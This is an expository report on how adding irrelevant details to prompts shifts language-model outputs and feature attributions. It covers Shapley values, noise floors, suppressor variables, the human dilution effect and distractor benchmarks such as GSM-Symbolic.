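# How stable language-model outputs and explanations are when irrelevant information is added

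## What can change when an irrelevant detail is added

A large language model is a program that writes a reply to a text, called the prompt. The reply depends on the whole prompt, so a detail that is irrelevant to the question can still change the reply. Researchers study this by running a model on a prompt with and without such a detail and comparing the two answers. Often they also compare two explanations, which are accounts of which parts of the prompt each answer was based on. The answer and the explanation can change independently, and most of the field's terms are used to distinguish these changes.

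For example, a prompt might contain a patient profile, with lines such as "age: 40", "diagnosis: bipolar disorder" and "sleeps five hours a night", and ask for a hospitalization risk score from 0 to 100. Someone then adds the line "likes chocolate". *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) lists this among fifty clinically insignificant details.

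Each line of the profile is a feature, meaning a piece of the input that can be present or absent. Experimenters choose the size of a feature, which may be a token, a word, a sentence or a whole field. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) built prompts from lists of symptoms, treated each symptom as one feature, and kept the surrounding question fixed.

### From a prompt to a score

A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the prompt asks for the single word HIGH or LOW instead of a number, and the model gives HIGH a probability of 0.30 and LOW 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 going to other tokens. Setting the other tokens aside gives

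P(HIGH, given HIGH or LOW) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60) ≈ 0.33

With "likes chocolate" in the profile, the two probabilities might become 0.33 and 0.57, and the ratio 0.37. LOW is still the more probable word, so anyone who looks only at the most probable answer sees no change. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, used this ratio to obtain diabetes risks from four models for 768 patients, adding up the probabilities of the different spellings of each word. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) applies the same ratio to a pair of words for survival and death, but cautions that the rescaling does not make it a calibrated risk. The ratio measures how probable the model makes one word relative to the other, so 0.37 does not mean that 37 in 100 such patients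 will end up in hospital.

The software turns probabilities into text by sampling, which means drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability. A temperature setting rescales the probabilities before the draw, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. At ordinary settings, the same profile may get a score of 40 on one run and 44 on the next, even when no irrelevant detail has been added.

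Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of what remains to how servers batch users' requests. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sum, so even the probabilities behind an answer can differ between identical queries. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), one run of a query gave a 90% probability to a grade of 3 and 10% to a grade of 4, and the next run gave 82% and 18%. ChatGPT wrote the grade 3 both times, but the probability-weighted mean rose from 3.10 to 3.18.

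Researchers need to know the noise floor, which is how much a metric varies from random sampling alone. If repeated runs of the original profile score between 40 and 44, a single score of 43 after adding a line about chocolate is not evidence that the line had any effect. Averaging over many runs can detect a smaller effect.

### Computed and stated attributions

An attribution is a number or statement saying how much a feature contributed to an output. A computed attribution is one that somebody works out from outside, by a method such as removing parts of the input or inspecting the model's arithmetic. The simplest method, leave-one-out (a form of occlusion), removes a single feature and records what happens. Write *h*(S) for the average score the model gives when the profile contains only the features in the set S, and X for the full set. The credit of a feature *x* is then

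*h*(X) − *h*(X without *x*)

If the average score is 43 with the chocolate line and 40 without it, chocolate receives a credit of +3.

Leave-one-out goes wrong where two features do the same work. Suppose that "sleeps three hours a night" and "lies awake until dawn" would each raise the score from 20 to 40 alone, and that the two together also give 40. Removing either line leaves the score at 40, so each receives zero credit, although either one can move the score by twenty points. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging the difference a feature makes over every possible set of the other features. For a profile of *n* features,

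φ(*x*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *h*(S with *x*) − *h*(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain *x*, and |S| is the number of features in S. With only the two sleep lines there are two such sets, the empty set and the set holding the other line, and each has weight one half. Each line gets half of 40 − 20 plus half of 40 − 40, which makes 10. The credits add up to 20, exactly the distance between the score of the full profile and the score of an empty one.

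A feature is a null player if adding it never changes the output, whichever other features are present. Its Shapley value is zero because it is a weighted sum of these changes, which are all zero.

Some computed attributions use the model's internal values. Liu and colleagues used gradients, which measure how steeply the odds of HIGH against LOW change with each token's internal values. In the profile they displayed, "glucose" and "148" were among the tokens with the most impact. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead calculates scores from the probabilities that a model outputs as it generates text.

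A stated attribution is what the model writes when asked what its answer was based on. For the example patient, it might read "diagnosis +15, sleep +8, likes chocolate −0.1". The model generates this list token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process forces the numbers to match what drove the score. Panda and colleagues collected lists of this kind, including one that gave liking vegetables a weight of −0.2, but had no way to check them.

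Faithfulness is the agreement between an attribution and what actually influenced the model's output. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested the faithfulness of models' own lists of the important words in a text. The lists from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, were faithful on only two of the tasks. Attributions calculated from outside the model can also be unfaithful. Leave-one-out, for example, assigned no importance to two lines about sleep that can each change the score.

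### Three things that can move, and four cases

Adding the irrelevant line about chocolate can change the output, the computed attribution and the stated attribution. Output stability is how little the output changes when task-irrelevant information is added. Attribution stability is how little this addition changes the credit given to the original features, and how little credit the added feature receives.

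Irrelevant information can make a model's answer wrong without making its written explanation much less consistent with that answer. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, added an economically irrelevant passage to sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems and gave both versions to thirty-eight language models. The passage lowered the probability of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points. But when the prompt asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the reasoning shown in 85% of responses with the passage, compared with 86% without it. These explanations are worked derivations that do not divide credit among features, so they are not quite stated attributions.

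Attributions can also change when the output barely does. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) took a photograph that an image classifier labelled "bull mastiff" and searched for a nearly identical version that would change the explanation as much as possible. The classifier gave the label a probability of 0.7308 on one image and 0.7307 on the other, but the maps of which pixels mattered looked remarkably different. Because they searched for a bad case, the example shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

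Crossing the two questions gives four cases. The scores and credits in the table belong to the imaginary patient.

| | Attribution holds | Attribution moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Output holds** | *Both hold.* The score stays at 40. Diagnosis and sleep keep their credit, and chocolate gets almost none. | *Only the attribution moves.* The score stays at 40, but credit passes from diagnosis to sleep, or to chocolate. |
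| **Output moves** | *Only the output moves.* The score goes to 43. Diagnosis and sleep keep their credit, and chocolate gets almost none. | *Both move.* The score goes to 43, and the credits change as well. |

The table applies separately to each kind of attribution, because the computed credits may stay the same while the reasons the model lists change, or vice versa.

With some methods, the output cannot change while the explanation stays the same, except within the noise. Exact Shapley values add up to the difference between the score of the full profile and the score of an empty one. Adding the chocolate line doesn't change the empty profile, so if the full profile's score rises by three points, the Shapley values must also rise by three points in total. Leave-one-out attributes the same three points directly to chocolate. A change in the output alone is therefore mainly worth looking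 for in stated attributions, where a model can repeat its old weights next to a new score, and in comparisons that record only the ranking of the features.

As the HIGH and LOW example showed, whether an output is stable depends on what is measured. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe a small neural network that predicted the same class for slightly altered inputs, even though its internal representations of some of them were close to those of the opposite class. They argue that an explanation should vary wherever the model's behaviour varies, so an unchanged label is a poor reason to demand an unchanged explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise distinguishes explanations that change because the model is unstable from those that change even though it is stable.

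The phrase "attributional stability" is recent and loosely used. This report takes it from the 2026 audit of psychiatric risk scores by Panda and colleagues. Older papers refer to the stability or robustness of explanations, which, according to *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019), "still lacks a proper definition".

Later papers define stability in different ways, so two papers that report "stability" may have measured different things. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) measures the overlap between the sets of important tokens before and after a small change to the prompt. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma, 2024) correlates the credit given to each word before and after noise alters 5% of the text. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue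 and colleagues) calls an explanation stable when including more features leaves the prediction unchanged, which is closer to output stability.

### Task-irrelevant and influential

A feature is task-irrelevant if it has no bearing on the correct answer, as determined by the task or by experts. It is influential if adding or removing it changes a given model's output, whether or not it should. For example, psychiatrists can judge whether a patient's taste for chocolate is relevant to hospitalization, but finding out whether it shifts a model's score requires running the model, and the result may differ for another model or patient.

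Whether a detail is relevant does not determine whether it influences the output. Chocolate is irrelevant but influential if it changes the score. Body mass index was relevant but had no influence in an experiment from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a simple model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, although it correlates with features the model did use. A model can also perform well without using all the relevant information. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a neural network that reached 100% accuracy in training using only the objects at the edge of each image, although its designers had meant it to use the central ones too.

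Chen and colleagues apply "irrelevant" to features that the model does not use. In their sense, a line about chocolate would be relevant if it changed the score.

The correct attribution depends on whether the detail influences the model, not on whether it is clinically relevant. If the chocolate line raises the average score from 40 to 43, a faithful attribution has to give chocolate credit for the shift. Giving it zero will look sensible to a psychiatrist but will misdescribe the model. Zero credit is right only for a feature that does not influence the model. For Shapley values the condition is stricter, because the feature must be a null player, which means that adding it never changes the output, whichever other features are present. If chocolate changes nothing in the full profile but moves the score when the diagnosis is missing, its Shapley value need not be zero.

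An explanation should arguably give an irrelevant detail zero weight in some cases, even when the detail affects the model's output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise and ask whether an explanation should include the noisy pixels. They say it depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging the model needs to see every influence on the output, including artifacts, while someone trying to understand the phenomenon behind the data is better served by the features the model uses consistently.

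Chen and colleagues reached a similar view by computing Shapley values in two ways. Breaking the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit, which is true to the model, while keeping them gave it some, which is true to the data. The first method worked much better for a loan applicant who wanted to lower a predicted risk of default, and the second recovered more of the causal genes in a simulated drug-response problem. Whether chocolate affected a risk score is a question about the model, so the first method applies.

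Even by that standard, a feature with zero credit may still influence the output, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) points out. The two sleep lines are an example. Each gets zero leave-one-out credit, so someone who saw only those credits would conclude that the patient's sleep played no part in the score, but deleting both lines would lower it by twenty points.

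## Choosing the added information and showing that it is irrelevant

The experimenter has to establish separately that an added line such as "likes chocolate" is irrelevant, because running a model with and without the line cannot show this. Random letters clearly have no bearing on hospitalization, but a model that handles them badly may still handle facts about patients well. Additions that look like real records are therefore more useful to test, although it is much harder to show that they are irrelevant.

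### Kinds of addition

Experimenters use at least seven kinds. The table gives an imaginary example of each for the psychiatric profile.

| Addition | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings | "vorlek qunst dabrif" | Extra text with no content |
| Random tokens | Words and fragments drawn blindly from a model's vocabulary | Extra text with real words but no statements |
| Unrelated passages | A web page about bridges | Fluent text on another subject |
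| Unrelated clauses inside the problem | "The clinic repainted its waiting room in May" | A statement mixed in with the facts of the case |
| Personal details | "likes chocolate" | A fact about the right person with no bearing on the question |
| Invisible characters and layout | Five blank lines after the question | Changes that a reader would not notice or would ignore |
| Repeated copies | "diagnosis: bipolar disorder", given twice | Length and emphasis without new information |

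Meaningless strings come closest to text that adds no information. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) generated random lowercase strings of three to eight letters, discarded any that were too common in English, and joined the rest with spaces. The resulting text contains almost no recognizable words or facts, so it is unlikely to provide a hint, but it still changed models' answers to a small fraction of questions. The paper also tested random tokens, random web pages, and a chat history in which the model had answered other questions from the same test. All of these can contain something related to the question by chance. Different kinds of text affected only partly overlapping sets of questions, so a result for one kind may not hold for the others.

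Even padding that looks neutral may affect performance. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which adding whitespace lowered performance and another in which adding a carefully tuned number of repeated meaningless tokens raised it.

Irrelevant clauses inside the problem test something different, because the model has to separate them from the facts it needs. Akimitsu's economically irrelevant passage was of this kind. Text on a different subject may be easier to ignore. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, cites earlier work in which models did best when the filler was completely unrelated.

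Some changes, at the other extreme, add no information. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked models to choose between two flights and found that inserting zero-width spaces, which are invisible, could shift a model's choice. Mohammadi wants researchers to declare in advance which edits present the same question and which are interventions meant to change the answer. Writing "costs only $200" instead of "costs $200" is an intervention, since "only" is there to make the price look small. A sentence stating that the respondent is a consumer is harder to classify. It adds little to a question about buying a flight, but it lowered one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to about one half.

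A second line giving the same diagnosis adds no new fact, although a reader might take it as emphasis. But if one copy is enough for the model to produce the same output, removing either copy changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both zero credit, as it did with the two lines about sleep. The original line then loses its credit even though the model's behaviour has not changed. Copies are therefore better for testing output stability than attribution stability.

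### Controls

Adding "likes chocolate" also lengthens the prompt, adds an item to a list and may push the diagnosis further from the question. To attribute a change in the output to the chocolate, an experimenter needs a third version of the prompt with filler of the same length in the same place. Panda and colleagues compared profiles of up to 65 features with a 15-feature baseline, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of what the added details say from the effect of the number of lines.

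Added texts should be matched in length by their number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues' contexts of 10,000 tokens averaged about 21,130 characters, or about two characters per token, whereas ordinary English has roughly four. A nonsense string with as many letters as an English sentence would therefore have about twice as many tokens. Tokenizers also differ between models, and Zhang and colleagues used one model's tokenizer to set the length for all the models.

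The position of the filler matters separately from its length. Zhang and colleagues placed their filler in a separate message before the question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* used blocks of 10 or 30 sentences in one experiment and scattered filler sentences through the text in another. Scattering also moves the relevant facts apart, so it tests something that a single block does not. The three models ranked differently on the clean and padded questions, so the best model on clean questions may not be the best on cluttered text.

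*Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, which compares ChatGPT with doctors in training, draws on an experiment that put a distracting feature at the start or end of a patient's description, or left it out. The doctors diagnosed significantly worse when the feature was present. However, these features strongly suggested a particular wrong diagnosis. A careful doctor should give such a clue some weight until other findings rule it out, so the clue is misleading rather than irrelevant. A drop in accuracy is therefore less surprising than it would be after an unrelated detail, such as a line about chocolate.

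Any single addition may also be unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues drew ten random contexts, and Panda and colleagues added personal details in random batches of five. Batches show how the number of details matters on average, but not which detail caused the effect. The wording around the addition should also vary. Mohammadi added "only" to 1,024 equivalent wordings of the flight question. For one model, the word raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. A study that used only one wording could have found either an increase or a decrease.

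A test also needs a change that *should* matter. Suppose the chocolate line moves the score by three points. That is a minor problem if changing "sleeps five hours a night" to "sleeps eight hours a night" moves the score by twenty. If the change in sleep also moves it by only three, the model is hardly using the profile. Mohammadi included a real price change among the wording edits for this reason. The comparison also catches a model that is stable only because it returns the same score, such as 40, for every patient.

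### Three senses of "irrelevant"

A detail can be causally irrelevant, meaning that changing it would not change the outcome, or statistically irrelevant, meaning that knowing it does not help predict the outcome. It can also be irrelevant in the sense that it has no influence on the model. Owning a pill organizer doesn't send anyone to hospital, but people who own one are more often ill, so a good model should use this detail even though it is causally irrelevant. For a prediction task, then, an addition is task-irrelevant when it is statistically irrelevant.

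Even the statistical sense has a trap in it, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, set out with two measurements. The target *y* is either 1 or −1. The first measurement is the target plus some noise, and the second is the noise alone:

x₁ = y + n

x₂ = n

Here x₂ is unrelated to *y*, and a model that saw only x₂ could do no better than guess. A model that saw only x₁ would do better but still make mistakes, because x₁ = 1 could mean that *y* is 1 with no noise or that *y* is −1 with noise of 2. With both measurements the answer is exact:

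x₁ − x₂ = y + n − n = y

The best predictor gives x₂ a weight of −1, although x₂ is unrelated to the target. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature.

Wilming and colleagues also work out the case where the two measurements share only part of their noise. If *c* is the correlation between the two noise terms and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, the best weight on x₂ is −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight on x₁. In the simple example, *c* is 1 and the standard deviations are equal, so the factor is −1 again. As long as the first measurement has any noise, a model should ignore x₂ only when the noise terms are uncorrelated.

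A detail that is unrelated to an outcome on its own can still help a model interpret other information. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because baseline blood pressure depends on age, a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. The same could be true of coffee drinking in the psychiatric profile. It is on Panda and colleagues' list of insignificant details, and on its own it may well be unrelated to hospitalization. But if the profile also includes "sleeps five hours a night", coffee is a possible harmless reason for the short sleep, and a model might be right to lower the score a little.

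So an addition has to be uninformative *given everything else in the prompt*:

P(outcome, given profile and addition) = P(outcome, given profile)

Asking experts whether each detail matters by itself does not establish this.

Suppressors also affect how to read an attribution. If x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and both measurements average zero, the Shapley values relative to that average are +3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, which add up to the output of 1. Gradients also give x₂ a non-zero score, as do most of the popular methods that Wilming and colleagues analysed. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a serious problem, because a doctor who sees a non-zero score for age may conclude that the model mistook age for a risk factor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) proposes counting a feature as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the target. One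 method that meets this standard here scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. It gives x₂ a score of zero because the output equals *y*, which is unrelated to *n*.

That zero is true to the data but not to the model, because replacing x₂ with its average changes the output from 1 to 3. Haufe and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the noise rises by one, both measurements rise by one and the output stays the same, so in that sense the model doesn't depend on the noise. But experiments that add text to a prompt change x₂ and leave x₁ alone. Changing x₂ alone by one changes the output by one, so the credit of −2 is correct for these experiments.

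### When mentioning a detail implies that it matters

A more awkward objection is that people seldom mention things for no reason, so even a detail with no predictive value can seem relevant once it is mentioned. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker's remarks are relevant. If a doctor writes "likes chocolate" in a request for a risk score, a sensible reader may wonder whether the patient binges on it. A model that shifts its score might be drawing the same inference as a person would.

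Some supposedly irrelevant details carry real information. Panda and colleagues' list of irrelevant details includes exercise, relationship status and skipping breakfast. One model gave the driving-licence field a weight of +0.5, with the explanation "potential barrier to accessing care", and a patient who cannot drive may indeed miss appointments. Panda and colleagues claim only that the details have "limited to no relationship" with risk, and they report no ratings by clinicians.

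Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people for decades. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict the student's grades, and the predictions were far from average in both directions. Adding facts that other people had judged completely irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, moved the predictions back towards the average, sometimes dramatically, a shift known as the dilution effect.

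Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the experiment with conditions that show how large the effect is. They measured how far each predicted grade average lay from 3.0, the typical value. With study hours alone, the mean distance was 0.575 grade points. Adding irrelevant facts (the student is cheerful, he plays tennis a few times a month) reduced it to 0.315, and adding facts that pointed the other way, such as a hard-working student finding courses boring, reduced it to 0.175. The irrelevant facts therefore moderated the predictions about two thirds as much as the counter-evidence did. Among participants who expected an interview about their judgments, the irrelevant facts cut the distance from 0.62 to 0.11. Many of these participants worked hard to find a use for the facts, including one who decided that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months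 must be emotionally unstable.

Tetlock and Boettger first treat this as an error, then offer a conversational defence of it. The experimenter chose to include the tennis, so participants had reason to think it mattered. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested this idea with product descriptions, warning half of the participants that some of the information might not be relevant. The warning called the usual rules of conversation into question, and participants who received it showed no dilution. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found at most weak support for the conversational explanation. Igou (2007) defended it in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*.

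In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) had witnesses in a murder case supply the facts, so that the facts would not seem to come from the experimenter. Testimony about threats raised the average belief in the defendant's guilt from 59% to 66%. In another group, which also read that the defendant took long strides and wore bright clothes, belief went from 63% to 61%. They conclude that the effect is not conversational. That seems too strong, because a witness is also a speaker, and the witness who described the clothes was unreliable.

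Better evidence against a purely conversational account comes from tasks in which nobody chooses what to mention. Suppose one box holds 70% white balls and 30% red, another holds 30% white and 70% red, and someone draws from one of them without saying which. Drawing a white ball and then a red one has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first box and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second, so the pair is no help in identifying the box. Tetlock and Boettger accept that dilution in tasks of this type looks like a clear mistake. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* suggests that people average their evidence when they should add it up, which would explain why a worthless item weakens the effect of a strong one.

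The choice of irrelevant facts also matters, which is another reason to sample many additions. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that the original facts diluted predictions because they made the student a less typical example of someone who studies a lot or a little. Facts that fit the type better can eliminate or reverse the effect.

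No published experiment appears to have run the dilution design on a language model. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) comes close. It compares more than twenty models with people on eleven causal judgment tasks and includes irrelevant context among the conditions. However, its tasks involve two causes of one effect, as in the suppressor example, rather than forecasts from strong evidence. Panda and colleagues used forecasts but recorded the absolute change in the score, which ignores its direction. A direct test would give a model the 3-hour and the 31-hour student, with and without the tennis, and check whether *both* predictions move towards the average, since a rise in both would show instability but not dilution.

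### Answering the objection

The most direct way to show that the additions are irrelevant is to have qualified people judge them. Tetlock and Boettger's procedure is a good model. They kept an item only if at least 80% of 45 students judged it worthless for the prediction, then asked a second group to judge the chosen items together. A third group checked that the items did not indicate an average student, which would have justified moving the prediction towards the middle. For a psychiatric score, the raters should be clinicians. They should also see each detail beside the rest of the profile. Tetlock and Boettger's raters did not see the study hours, so their test would not catch a suppressor, a detail that is worthless alone but improves the prediction when combined with other information.

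Adding meaningless strings avoids the dispute over whether the added content is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger expected dilution in people to disappear when the added facts were absurdly remote, such as methane storms on Jupiter. Models' answers can still change after a block of pseudo-words, from which nobody could infer what a speaker meant. Such inferences therefore can't explain all of the instability in models, though they may still explain the part that comes from personal details. This control is cleaner than the others but imperfect, because the model might treat the gibberish as a sign of a corrupted prompt.

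A third option is to tell the model that some details may be irrelevant. This warning is also an addition, so it has to be tested both with and without the chocolate line, which makes four prompts. If chocolate shifts the score only when the warning is absent, that supports the conversational explanation. If the score shifts even with the warning, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to follow the instruction. People can fail in the same way. Tetlock and Boettger told their participants that the information might not be useful, and their predictions still moved. At the very least, the prompt should not tell the model to use every detail. Panda and colleagues suspect that an instruction to weigh every feature numerically contributed to the unstable scores under one of their prompts.

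How much the objection matters also depends on whether someone chose the text. If a doctor types a sentence about chocolate, it is reasonable to infer something from the choice to include it. But nobody selects the details when software copies every field of a record into a prompt, or when a coding agent reads a long log file before making a small edit. In those settings, it is a mistake for a model to treat each detail as if it were there for a reason, even though doing so would be natural in conversation.

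## Measuring how far outputs move

The most direct measure of output stability is the change in a model's accuracy when irrelevant text is added to the prompt. In early experiments on school arithmetic, accuracy dropped sharply. In later experiments with meaningless text, average accuracy barely moved, but models did much better or much worse on particular questions. These changes largely cancel out in an average, so researchers needed other metrics to detect them.

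### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence before the question in each of 100 arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The inserted sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. They varied the topic, people and numbers in these sentences to produce 58,052 altered problems, and tested models on 4,000 of them.

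Given one worked example of step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was on another topic (80.7%). The 95% is somewhat inflated because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Any rewording of the problems might have caused some of the drop.

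They also counted the problems that the model solved in every altered version and found only 6 out of 100. This count depends heavily on the number of versions. If each problem has 40 versions, a model that solves each version with an independent probability of 0.95 will solve all 40 only 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. The count is therefore useful for comparing prompts on the same test but not for comparing different tests.

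Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 sampled answers helped more, raising accuracy to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 samples was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the irrelevant sentence made the right answer less likely but rarely prevented the model from producing it.

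Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added clauses that are harder to dismiss. They called them "NoOp" clauses because they seem to require an arithmetic operation but do not. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On the full test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Adding eight solved versions of the same question without the NoOp clause to the prompt did not restore some models' accuracy, although it helped a few weaker models a lot.

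Mirzadeh and colleagues take these drops as evidence that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning, but some of the added clauses allow another explanation. One problem asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The o1 models left the donated items out of the comparison. A person might do the same, because an "if" clause in a question usually matters to the answer. The conversational objection to irrelevant details therefore applies to at least part of this result.

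The test also lacked a control for the extra text. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their NoOp problems, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, wrote new ones and compared them with filler of the same length. Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step, scored as follows:

| Added clause | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| Filler without numbers | 94.1% |
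| Filler with the same numbers as the NoOp clause | 89.8% |
| NoOp clause | 78.0% |

The extra length accounted for about one point of the drop, a spare number for about four more, and the suggestion of an operation for about twelve. Most of the drop therefore came from the suggested operation, and Qu and Gomes trace this effect to a particular set of attention heads. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, used synthetic problems with precisely controlled distractors and found that the distractors affected both the steps a model chose and the accuracy of its arithmetic.

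Stronger models now largely pass the 2023 test. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini the test's most distracting sentences, and the models' accuracy stayed high whether they reasoned briefly or at length. NoOp clauses may still be a problem, but Qu and Gomes tested only open-weight models from 2024, so their figures may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

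### Changes that cancel out

Zhang and colleagues designed two metrics to detect changes that cancel out in the average. They placed blocks of random pseudo-words before questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions).

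Write sᵢ₀ for the probability that a model answers question *i* correctly with nothing added, and sᵢⱼ for the probability when block *j* comes before the question. With M different blocks, the change for question *i* is

Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

A negative Δᵢ means that the irrelevant text hurts on that question, and a positive one means that it helps. The mean of Δᵢ over all N questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. *Instability* is the mean of its absolute value:

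Instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

*Worst-tail Degradation* is the average drop among the questions that lose the most. Zhang and colleagues use the worst 10%.

Suppose a test has four questions, and the changes are +0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. The mean change is 0, so accuracy looks stable. Instability is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The worst quarter of the test is the one question that dropped, so degradation over the worst quarter is 0.5.

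Averaged over all questions, the size of the gains is half of (Instability + mean change), and the size of the losses is half of (Instability − mean change). In the example, both are 0.125.

Both metrics miss some changes. Because Δᵢ averages over the blocks first, a question that one block makes easier and another makes harder by the same amount gets a Δᵢ of zero. The metrics also record only whether an answer is correct, so a model that switches from one wrong answer to another counts as stable. Finally, they require a correct answer to compare against. A psychiatric risk score for a single patient has none, so the clinical audit by Panda and colleagues measured the change in the score itself.

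### The noise floor

A model that returns only text does not show the probabilities sᵢ₀ and sᵢⱼ directly, so Zhang and colleagues estimated them by sampling at a temperature of 1. For each question, they drew 20 answers with nothing added and 20 with pseudo-words added, 2 for each of ten pseudo-word blocks. A second model graded the answers.

Estimates from so few samples differ even when the added text does nothing, and taking absolute values turns these random differences into apparent instability. The size of the effect is easy to work out for a numerical score. Suppose that independent runs of a prompt give normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of *s*, and that an experimenter averages *n* runs with the irrelevant line and *n* without it. Each average has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between them has a variance of 2s²/n. The average absolute value of a normal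 variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ is σ√(2/π). If the line has no effect, the average absolute difference is therefore

√(2s²/n) × √(2/π) = 2s / √(πn)

Even if an added line has no effect, the average output over five runs with it will differ from the average over five runs without it by about 0.50*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs of the same prompt. For example, if a hospitalization risk score has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, an irrelevant line about chocolate will seem to move the score by about 2 points even if it does nothing. Halving this chance difference takes four times as many runs.

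When answers are scored as right or wrong, the standard deviation *s* is √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of a right answer. If a model gets a question right half the time, *s* is 0.5, and with 20 runs in each condition the formula gives a floor of almost 13 percentage points. A question the model always gets right or always gets wrong adds no noise. The average floor over a whole benchmark is much lower, presumably because models answer most questions consistently. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, it was 2.1 points.

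Worst-tail Degradation has a higher floor, because selecting the questions with the largest apparent drops also selects questions whose scores fell by chance. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, this floor was 10.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues estimated both floors with a bootstrap, a method that redraws samples from data already collected. For each question, they redrew one imitation baseline group and ten imitation context groups from the 20 answers given without added text. All the groups came from the same 20 answers, so any difference between them was noise. They computed both metrics on the imitation data, repeated the procedure 1,000 times, and subtracted each metric's average from its observed value. For GPT-5.4, the observed Worst-tail Degradation was 36.8 points, and subtracting the floor of 10.6 left 26.2.

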